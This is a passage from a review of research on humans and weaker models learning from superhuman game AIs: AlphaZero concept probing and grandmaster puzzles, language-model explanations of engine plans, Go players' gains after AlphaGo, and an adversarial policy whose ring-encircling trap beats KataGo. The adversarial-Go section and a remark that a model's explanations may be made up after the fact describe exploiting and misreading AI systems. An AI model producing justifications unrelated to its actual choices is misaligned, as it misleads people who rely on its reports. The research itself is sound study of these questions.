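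In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that human ideas were harder to detect in the deeper layers of another network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Their probes recognised six ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers. By the fifteenth of 18 layers, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%. They concluded that the deeper layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers only have to pick a move, so the network may have used the human ideas earlier and then discarded them.

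Their probes were also less accurate on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The drop ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the idea and the type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had memorised familiar patterns instead of learning general principles.

Probes can only detect ideas that somebody has already defined, so they show which ideas an engine shares with people. These are the ideas players least need to learn.

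### Finding an idea without a name

Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that only AlphaZero had, so they started from its decisions instead of a list of human ideas. They assumed that when AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, some idea explains the choice and is reflected in the network's internal numbers.

At the end of the main part of the network, the 256 numbers on each square make 16,384 in all. A concept, in this study, is a set of weights for those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score for the concept. The researchers looked for weights that score the chosen line at least as high as a rejected line at every step:

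minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the list of the network's numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The dot stands for the weighted sum. Many sets of weights meet the condition, so the method takes the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

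Suppose a network had only three numbers for each position:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 4, 7, 3 | 6, 2, 1 |
| After two moves | 5, 8, 3 | 3, 4, 5 |

Only the second number is higher in the chosen line both times. The method would therefore give that number a positive weight and ignore the other two. (As printed, the formula would also accept weights that are all zero, so in practice the chosen line presumably has to score higher by some margin.)

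Some plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off a few moves later, so the weights were less likely to fit by coincidence.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used only positions in which the final AlphaZero and a version 75 rating points weaker preferred different moves, to avoid rediscovering the basics. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier and longer account of the same study, reports 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games. The method can miss ideas that a weighted sum doesn't capture, and it looks for a single idea behind each plan when there may be several.

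### Which ideas another network could learn

Weights that fit one position may be useless in others. The researchers therefore searched AlphaZero's games for other positions where the same weights favoured the chosen line. They called these positions prototypes and used them as teaching examples.

They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which could play chess but agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some of the concept's prototypes and tested it on the others. To distinguish learning the concept from general improvement, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

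In the published examples, the copy trained on prototypes learned faster. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. It also did better on random positions than the copy trained on random positions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the prototypes being unusually instructive positions, regardless of the concept they illustrated.

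This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed the ones that didn't seem new. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and found the main patterns of variation in its internal numbers for each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero patterns than from the grandmaster patterns, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

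A concept that passes the second test fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people might still know it. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom play it, perhaps because it is too risky under time pressure.

### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one of the prototypes, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster who saw it moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then drops back to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

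Whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7 determines whether a queen sacrifice works for White. In one line, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and Black attacks White's queen. White lets Black take the queen and gets a knight and a bishop for it. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and a bishop as six together, so the trade looks bad for White. White then calmly develops more pieces and stands better, because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

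Players already knew the trick of using a bishop to provoke a pawn move. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and pointed out that the pawn on h6 would give White's pawns something to attack. It may be new to use such a small provocation to prepare a sacrifice that helps only in the long run.

Another prototype of the same concept looks different. AlphaZero quietly moves White's queen to d2, and in some lines White later pushes the pawn to b4, even though that pawn shelters the White king on b1. The grandmaster described this plan as "not natural". Schut and colleagues think the concept involves improving one's own pieces and exploiting tactical weaknesses to restrict the opponent, but they admit it is perhaps not clear exactly what the two examples have in common.

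The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of this concept's first four puzzles, but found it in two of four new ones after studying the answers. In one of these, the right move was to put a bishop on b3, forcing a Black rook to a passive square before White began to play on the other side of the board. If the improvement was more than luck, the grandmaster had learned an idea that the researchers could not clearly define.

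### Three phases and four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion, and Gukesh won the title after taking part. The researchers did not reveal which player got which score.

Each player worked at home. In the first phase, they spent two hours on a set of puzzles, giving a move and their thoughts about each position. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They showed four puzzles per concept in each phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or what the concept was. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave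 a wrong reason for it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, though the fourth only slightly. The players saw 13 concepts between them. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

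One of the failures involved giving up a pawn to gain space. The player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new position afterwards. The player had considered the right move, a pawn push to a4, but rejected it because Black could keep the extra pawn with a rook move. In AlphaZero's line, White then pushes the pawn further, because the rook is badly placed on its new square. Schut and colleagues suggest that people tend to give material and king safety more weight than AlphaZero does, and that the player may have needed more examples.

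### How far to trust the scores

Schut and colleagues report that the players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts comes to 0.85, but the standard error, which indicates how far chance could have shifted the average, looks too small.

The standard error depends on how much the results differ from one concept to the next, and the published counts set a minimum for it. Each concept's score changes by a whole number of puzzles, so the most even way to reach a total of 11 with eight rises, three ties and two falls is five rises of two puzzles, three rises of one and two falls of one. This gives a standard error of about 0.32, and any other combination gives a larger one. The appendix to the 2023 account doesn't list the scores for each concept or explain the calculation,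 and Schut and colleagues say privacy prevents them from releasing individual answers.

The result is weaker with the corrected figure but doesn't disappear. In the best case, an average gain or loss this large would occur about 2% of the time if the lesson did nothing, and the plausible range for the true gain would be about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. A cruder test that looks only at the direction of each change gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

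A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group. The players may have improved because they had warmed up, or because they noticed that the answers were often quiet, surprising moves. In the second case, they would have learned the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, but not the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for moves that aren't obvious. In their test on the earlier AlphaZero, they had addressed the same problem by training another copy on random positions. In a similar test with people, some grandmasters would study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, and then everyone would solve the same final puzzles.

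Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero's move forced the draw at once, but the grandmaster commented that "practically no one would play it", because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. Another puzzle had so many reasonable moves that the researchers called it uninformative. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

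The researchers discarded most of the concepts before any person saw them, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, or whether ideas that are hard for a network to learn are also hard for a grandmaster.

Even so, the result is evidence against the strongest claims about what a gap in ability makes impossible to teach. Some of the world's best players seem to have learned to find moves they had been missing after a few hours with a far stronger program. They were given only examples, with no explanation in words. Teaching by example suits pattern knowledge, and here it relied on pupils who could work out for themselves why a line of moves was good.

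### Putting an engine's plan into words

Most players would get much less from a bare list of moves. Cui and colleagues tested whether a language model could describe an engine's plan well enough for someone else to follow it.

Stockfish generated a small tree of moves for each of 100 puzzles, containing the player's best move, the opponent's three best replies, the best answer to each, and so on. A language model described this tree in ordinary English, and another model then played the puzzle with access to the description. The score was Stockfish's evaluation of the final position, converted into a winning chance between 0 and 1.

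A player could do well on this test by memorising the expected moves. To prevent that, the researchers tried three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continued with the one the player answered worst.

The models playing the puzzles were o3 and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. In these results, o3 also wrote the descriptions.

| Help available | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
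|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Names of the relevant concepts | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Description of the tree | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Description after up to three rounds of revision | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| The tree itself | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Perfect play | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Concept names, such as "fork" or "king safety", didn't help o3 and helped the weaker model only somewhat. A player who knows that a puzzle involves a fork still has to find it. When o3 wrote a description from the concept names alone, the weaker model's score rose to 0.48, partly because o3 had included some specific moves.

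Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a plan into words is "beneficial but lossy", because the first descriptions usually did worse than the tree. But their table suggests the loss can be avoided. After o3 criticised and rewrote its descriptions, they were as useful to o3 as the tree and slightly more useful to the weaker model. The same procedure made gpt-oss-120b's descriptions worse, probably because it lacked the chess knowledge to identify what was missing.

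Descriptions in words also have the advantage of growing much more slowly than the tree, which gets longer very quickly as it includes more of the opponent's replies. With six replies at each turn, some trees were too long for o3 to read.

The researchers repeated the test with 30 university students, most of them casual players. The puzzles and their human-written solutions came from a children's book on chess tactics. When the opponent made only the expected replies, the students scored 0.45 without help, 0.57 with the book's solutions and 0.60 with o3's descriptions; perfect play would have scored 0.72. When the test tried three replies, the students scored 0.44, 0.53 and 0.51 respectively. The students' scores varied a good deal.

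By these figures, o3's descriptions closed more than half of the gap to perfect play when the opponent did what the plan expected, but only about a quarter when the opponent could do something else. The surgeons who taught colonoscopy were similarly better at listing the steps than at describing the decisions. It is easy to describe a plan as a single sequence of events and leave out what to do if something else happens.

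On the harder test, people did slightly better with the book's solutions, while o3 did slightly better with its own descriptions. The differences are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about Kim and colleagues' proposal to use language models as cheap substitutes for human pupils.

The students had the description of each puzzle in front of them while they solved it. The experiment therefore shows that words can convey some of an engine's plan to a person, which is more than a single move. It does not show transfer, because the students might not play better the next day without the descriptions.

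### Reasons that hold in other positions

A reason is useful later only if it applies to positions the learner hasn't seen. Press and Golubev (2026) built a test for this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They asked language models to explain why one move was better than another by naming motifs, which are features that a position either has or lacks. The models wrote each motif as a short program that returns yes or no.

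For each of 100 positions from master-level games, Stockfish played on from its best move and from a weaker alternative. This produced some positions where the player had kept an advantage and others where they had not. The models received four of each. A good motif should appear in the first kind but not the second, including in positions the models did not receive.

The researchers also tested motifs on positions that looked much like the good ones but had lost the advantage. They produced these by starting from the better move and letting the player go wrong later. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" might perfectly separate the positions after the two moves, but it would fail this test because the pawn is still on d6 after the advantage has gone.

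Each motif was tested on eight unseen positions of each of the three kinds, and its score was its lowest accuracy on any one kind. A motif with correct results on seven of the good positions, six of the ordinary bad ones and two of the traps would score 25%.

When the researchers simply asked for motifs, the eight models averaged 7.9%. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, scored lowest at 3.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest at 17.3%. Many of the motifs described superficial details, such as White's queen standing on d1 and Black's on a5. The models' explanations of the given positions were fluent, but few would have helped anyone in another game.

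Press and Golubev then had each model collect motifs before explaining anything, using a method they call BinProp. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposed a motif and was told how often it occurred in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. A material lead, for example, occurred in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The method kept a motif if its frequency was over one percentage point higher in winning positions and it didn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, the method picked motifs that were useful in general and fit the positions involved well.

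Every model did better this way. Fable 5 rose from last place to first with 29.6%, and the average was 23.5%. The method also raised all eight models' scores in Go, where Fable 5 went from 15.9% to 31.4%. The models evidently knew enough to produce better reasons, but they needed to test their ideas against many positions first.

The percentages are better for comparing explanations than for judging how good any of them is. A motif's score is its worst result out of three, so a program that always answered yes would score zero, while one that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35%, more than any model achieved in chess. Unlike coin tosses, real features tend to be present in nearly all of a group of related positions or in almost none, so a motif that fails the trap usually fails it completely.

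Two further checks suggest that the scores measure something useful. When the researchers used sets of ten motifs to evaluate positions, the higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often. Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They chose BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, although the margin of error included an even split. On questions where at least three quarters of the players agreed, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 68% of the time.

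But the players were judging explanations, not learning from them. In the word-game experiment, readers preferred the best performers' advice even though it helped them no more than anyone else's.

Some of the motifs would also be hard for a person to use. Many were familiar, such as having more material or both bishops, but 19 of Fable 5's 20 motifs combined several ideas. One motif could be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king, provided that further conditions held. A program can check such a list instantly, but Biederman and Shiffrar found that people have extraordinary difficulty learning rules that combine several features, and a chess player must also apply them in limited time.

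Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's own reasoning. This may not matter much for teaching, because a learner needs a reason that works, even if it differs from whatever led the engine to its move. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the engine.

### A model that plays and explains its moves

In all these experiments, one system chose the moves and people or another system had to make sense of them. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tried to combine the two jobs in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Their model, QUEEN, joins a Leela network to a small language model through connections that let the language model read Leela's internal numbers. The researchers first trained the connections with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check or what would stand on a certain row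 after a series of moves.

They then improved the explanations in seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN suggested three promising moves in a position and explained the position that would follow each one. A second language model combined these into a single explanation of why one move was best and what was wrong with the others. QUEEN then trained on the combined version, so it gradually learned to produce such explanations without first looking ahead.

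QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on Lichess, where the median grandmaster's blitz rating is 2730. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger general model, reached 2071. QUEEN is still weaker than the Leela network it reads from. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt" and attribute it to the difficulty of expressing an expert's hidden knowledge in language. The gap may also simply arise because a small language model reads Leela's numbers imperfectly.

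QUEEN was better at choosing moves than at justifying them. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole line it gave in support did so only 66.6% of the time, which was still better than any other model tested. A learner studying its analysis would therefore encounter a serious mistake in about a third of the lines.

QUEEN's explanations were weaker still. GPT-5.6 Sol graded them from 1 to 5 on how accurately they used chess ideas and described the purpose of each move. QUEEN averaged 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol itself. GPT-5.6 Sol may have graded its own work generously, but Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN despite playing much worse chess. Stockfish could catch bad moves during training, but nothing comparable checked the explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues think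 that when QUEEN wrongly describes a position as containing a familiar pattern, the error can survive the merging step and enter the next round of training.

QUEEN's explanations may also be unrelated to how it chooses its moves. The researchers were concerned that it might copy Leela's choice and then make up a justification, so they looked at 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This makes simple copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose a move in its own way and give an unrelated reason for it.

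Of the experiments on explaining engines, only the one with four grandmasters tested people on new positions without help. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test whether reading QUEEN's explanations makes anyone a better player.

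## How human play changed after superhuman engines

Tournament rules forbid players to consult an engine during a game, so if professionals play better after strong engines appear, they have probably learned something from the engines that they can apply in their own games. Researchers can therefore use game records to test transfer in far more people than the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, although access to engines was not randomly assigned.

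Go offers the clearest comparison of human play before and after superhuman engines, because its programs went from amateur level to superhuman in a few years. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones form a group, which the opponent captures by filling the last empty point next to it.

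In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game became famous because hardly any professional would have considered it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Anyone could replay the move that evening, but copying it would rarely help because the same position would almost never recur.

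### Seventy years of professional moves

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 to find out whether the players had improved. The moves came from the first 60 of each game. For each one, the superhuman engine KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between those chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player scores 97.

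They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that departed from the historical record. If somebody had already played the first nine moves in that order, but nobody had followed them with this tenth move, the tenth is the novel one. Its novelty score is 60 minus its move number, so a novel tenth move scores 50 and a novel 25th move scores 35.

The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis accounts for who was playing, so the rise isn't just due to stronger players replacing weaker ones. The novelty of play had been gradually falling, as expected when more sequences are already on record, but it jumped at about the same time.

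New moves also became much less risky. Before AlphaGo, a new move reduced a player's winning chances by about 0.61 percentage points more than a familiar move at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points. Shin and colleagues leave open whether players improved because they experimented more, or because engines helped them both to experiment and to avoid bad experiments.

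### Watching the moves and questioning the engine

Professional Go players did not improve much just from seeing AlphaGo play. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, could tell this because AlphaGo's game records came out before AI study tools did. Players had records of its matches from March 2016 and of 50 games it had played against itself from May 2017, but they did not have the program. The open-source engine Leela Zero came out in October 2017, and developers soon built study tools around it.

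With these tools, a player could load any position and see the engine's candidate moves, its estimate of the winning chances after each one and the continuation it predicted. Suppose a professional had lost a game after defending a corner. AlphaGo's records almost certainly didn't contain that position, but Leela Zero might show that the defence had lowered the player's winning chances from 52% to 44% and that a move on the far side of the board would have kept them at 52%. If the player thought the corner would then die, they could play out the attack and see the engine's replies.

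Shin, Kim and Kim compared 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals with Leela Zero's choices. In the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, the gap in quality between the players' moves and the engine's hardly narrowed, even though players argued at length about why AlphaGo had moved as it did. After Leela Zero's release, the gap narrowed markedly in the first 50 moves of a game but not between moves 51 and 140.

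Other things might have changed in late 2017, so the researchers also looked at players who couldn't study with the new tools. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. While serving, Go professionals could enter at most one tournament a month and lacked the time and powerful computers needed to study with an engine. They showed no significant improvement as a group. After the open-source engines appeared, players outside the military improved by 0.28 percentage points per move more than those serving (standard error 0.09).

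Military service itself does not seem to have held players back. When the researchers made the same comparison for men who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, players outside the military did no better than those inside. This makes the Korean comparison some of the best evidence that access to engines caused the improvement.

The comparison between players inside and outside the military is weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves taught nothing. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, players outside the military gained only 0.08 points more than those inside, but the standard error was 0.13. The true advantage could have been anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.34 points, which includes the gain players made later with the tools.

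Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players need to see an engine's "reasoning process", not just its actions. But players still had to work out the reasons themselves from Leela Zero's numbers and lines of play. The tools also gave them unlimited examples and immediate feedback on their own mistakes, which a few dozen finished games could not provide. The study can't separate the effects of these benefits. Professionals seem to have learned once they could ask the engine about positions that puzzled them, as pupils do with a good tutor.

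A laboratory experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues shows how a good solution can fail to spread when people see only the moves. Participants chose an eight-step path through a small network, gaining or losing points at each step. Each first watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's path, so solutions could pass down a chain of eight players. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm. It was about as good as a person overall, but more likely to take a large early loss for larger gains later.

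The person directly after the algorithm in a chain did better than people in the other chains, but this advantage soon disappeared further down the chain. People were less faithful in copying paths that began with a large loss, so they did not pass on the algorithm's best ideas. Go professionals were in a better position because they could keep consulting the engine.

### Who gained most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the gains more closely in 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. They compared play before and after February 2017, when an update gave an earlier program, Leela, the kind of network AlphaGo used. Before the update, each move a player made in the opening (the first 30 moves) lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards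 the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, or about 30%. Over a player's 15 opening moves, this reduction adds up to roughly 11 points.

The improvement was gradual. In the first quarter after the update, it was only about 0.22 points per move, which fits Shin, Kim and Kim's finding of little change before October 2017.

Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger people are more willing to trust an algorithm and more comfortable with software. They had no record of who used an engine, so the gap may also come from younger players having more free time, more ambition or quicker memories. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo had been much lower.

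Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones. The bottom fifth reduced their average loss by up to 49%, and the top tenth by up to 45%. The top tenth's improvement is remarkable because no human teacher could have shown them much. The researchers quote Shin Jin-seo, who ranked first in the world in 2020, as saying that players used to replay games together and discuss which moves were mistakes, and that engines had made such discussions almost meaningless.

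Game results suggest that the players improved, rather than just learning to play more like the engine that graded their moves. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016 and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019, although the gain was only 2.4 percentage points after the researchers controlled for other differences. Among the Korean professionals, winners' moves were also closer in quality to the engine's than losers' moves were.

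### Did players just memorise openings?

The improvement in professional play does not seem to come only from memorising the engine's openings. Shin and colleagues tested this on their 5.8 million moves by removing the roughly 40% that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose sharply after 2016. It also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

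The researchers also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21. To check whether the new moves were copied from engines, the researchers generated 600,000 moves of engine play and added them to the historical record as if they dated from before AlphaGo. If players had been repeating what engines usually play, many of their apparent novelties would have counted as old, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

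These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorising, but a position can be new as a whole and still contain familiar parts. Go games usually begin in the corners, where players have developed standard exchanges over centuries. A professional who has memorised an exchange that the engine rates highly can use it in many games. Tools such as Leela Zero also let players prepare for an opponent's likely departures from that exchange.

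*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) analysed games from 2003 to 2021 and found that professionals learned a small set of corner patterns from engines. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play begins. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns together made up 8–13% of the total. After strong engines became available, the share of the top four rose to 37%. A pattern that had hardly ever appeared before became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7%.

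Another of their measures is the chance that two games picked at random use the same pattern, calculated by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares. It rose from about 0.5% to 5%, as if the players had gone from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

The strongest professionals converged the most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that it takes great skill to see why an engine's pattern works and how to follow it up. The top players may also study harder. Weaker professionals improved their move quality more, even though they converged less, because they started with more mistakes to remove.

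Players also began to spend less time on the corner patterns and more on the later moves, presumably because they had prepared the patterns at home. Memory helps least with the later moves, and players have learned least about them. Younger players' extra gain, calculated from the figures in Choi and colleagues' study of move quality, was about 0.2 points per move in the first 30 moves but only about 0.02 over the next 150. Players had room to improve in these later moves, since Shin, Kim and Kim found that human moves fall furthest behind the engine's in the middle of the game.

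Memorising therefore probably explains much of the improvement, but not all of it. Professionals now play better even for some moves beyond the patterns they could have prepared, but the benefit then disappears.

Opening play as a whole changed less than corner play did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves, which largely determine an opening's family. These moves were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and became moderately more varied when engines arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018 and then settled. No new family of openings appeared, whereas professionals in the 1930s had invented several.

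Professionals also took advice on trust before they used engines. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of a popular opening. The move had a respectable record of wins, but professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards.

### A trend that began before AlphaGo

Engines might also have changed how players handle the whole board. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treat the groups of stones and the disputed areas on the board as points in a network. To measure the links between them, they place an extra stone at random, record how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changes, and repeat this many times. If the forecasts for two areas tend to shift together, the link between them is strong. Tension is high when many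 strong links connect, so a move in one fight affects several others.

Professionals since 2016 have kept more tension on the board than their predecessors, and only slightly less than Leela Zero. But tension had already started rising around 2008, after almost three decades with little change. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled well above its pre-2008 level.

The rise began around the time that Go programs such as Crazy Stone improved, as Cerioli and colleagues point out, but these programs are a doubtful explanation because they were still much weaker than professionals. Choi and colleagues put Crazy Stone's rating at just under 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans, and found no improvement in professional play after its 2015 release. Online play and a growing number of strong players seem at least as likely to have started the rise. AlphaGo may have sped it up,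 but part of the later improvement might have happened anyway.

Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, because beginners start fights they can't resolve, so more tension also doesn't necessarily mean better play. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate towards the end of the middle game, while engines' error rates stay low. Players may have become more willing to enter complicated positions without learning to manage them as an engine does.

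### Why the best chess players changed less

Human chess showed no such change when neural engines arrived. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared over 11.6 million decisions from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of Stockfish 16. It covered the world's top 20 players in each year, along with the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. The overall top 20 improved gradually, mainly between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. Juniors improved suddenly in about 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet gave them strong engines and huge collections of games.

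AlphaZero's first games appeared in 2017, and the chess engine Leela followed in 2018, but the best players did not clearly improve afterward. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had changed his style. He went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020, but measured by Stockfish, he had played slightly better in the early 2010s.

One likely reason is that chess players already had superhuman teachers. Commercial engines caught up with the best humans in the mid-2000s and were about 200 rating points ahead before neural networks arrived. Go professionals went almost directly from programs too weak to teach them anything to programs that no human could beat. Some chess players also already averaged 97% accuracy over a year, so their scores could show little further improvement.

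The way Bilalić and colleagues measured quality could also have hidden some learning. They left out the first ten moves of every game because top players know them by heart, but Go players improved most in the opening. Their data end in 2021, a year after Stockfish adopted a neural network, and the pandemic, and perhaps the spread of faster games, hurt play in the last two years of the data. A player who learned from AlphaZero to set opponents harder problems might also win more often without choosing Stockfish's move more often.

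*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports that draws in slow games became about four percentage points more common by the end of 2021, after neural engines became free and widely available in late 2020. Ratings hardly changed, but they measure players relative to each other, so they can stay the same if everyone improves equally. The increase in draws is consistent with players being better prepared, though the pandemic also disrupted tournaments in the same period.

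Much weaker chess machines had helped ordinary players decades earlier. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares West German and Soviet players, because chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. West German players, who could practise against the machines throughout the 1980s, improved more over that time than Soviet players, with the benefit going to those who were weaker than the machines.

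These computers were opponents more than teachers. They played moves without giving any analysis, and they were useful mainly because good human opponents were scarce. But they did not make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes.

### An amateur beats a top Go engine

In one case, a person learned a technique from a program, with striking results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program lures KataGo into forming a ring around some of the program's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while playing decoy moves elsewhere. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring.

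Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied records of the program's games and then used the plan without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported the score correctly but named the opponent only as KataGo. In the game Pelrine lost, the ring was captured as planned, but the engine still had enough territory to win, according to *Human games*, the team's own record of the matches.

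Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone handicap, a lead with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone. With the same plan, Pelrine won a game against a new KataGo network at a setting that should have been far beyond any human, and six of nine games against Leela Zero. Since these were new games that Pelrine played alone, they are strong evidence of transfer, even without a formal comparison.

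The program needed hundreds of millions of training steps to perfect the attack, but a person could learn it from examples because it has one main idea, which is to build the trap around the ring while keeping the engine busy. Pelrine already had the skill to carry out the details.

The program could teach only a very narrow skill, however. It was far better than any human at defeating KataGo, but Tony Wang, another member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it comfortably by playing normally. The plan it taught would therefore probably be little use against a person who noticed they were being surrounded.

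## How well language models teach weaker models and people

Language models can explain their answers in words, which engines cannot. Researchers can also pair almost any teacher with any student, so they can test whether teaching gets worse as the gap in ability between them widens. When the students are people, researchers can also test what they retain once the model is taken away.

### Training a student on worked solutions

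Much of the evidence comes from distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, usually to get a model that is cheaper to run. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the standard procedure for teaching reasoning this way:

1. The teacher writes out its reasoning and answer for each problem in a training set.
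2. The researchers throw away the solutions that reach a wrong answer.
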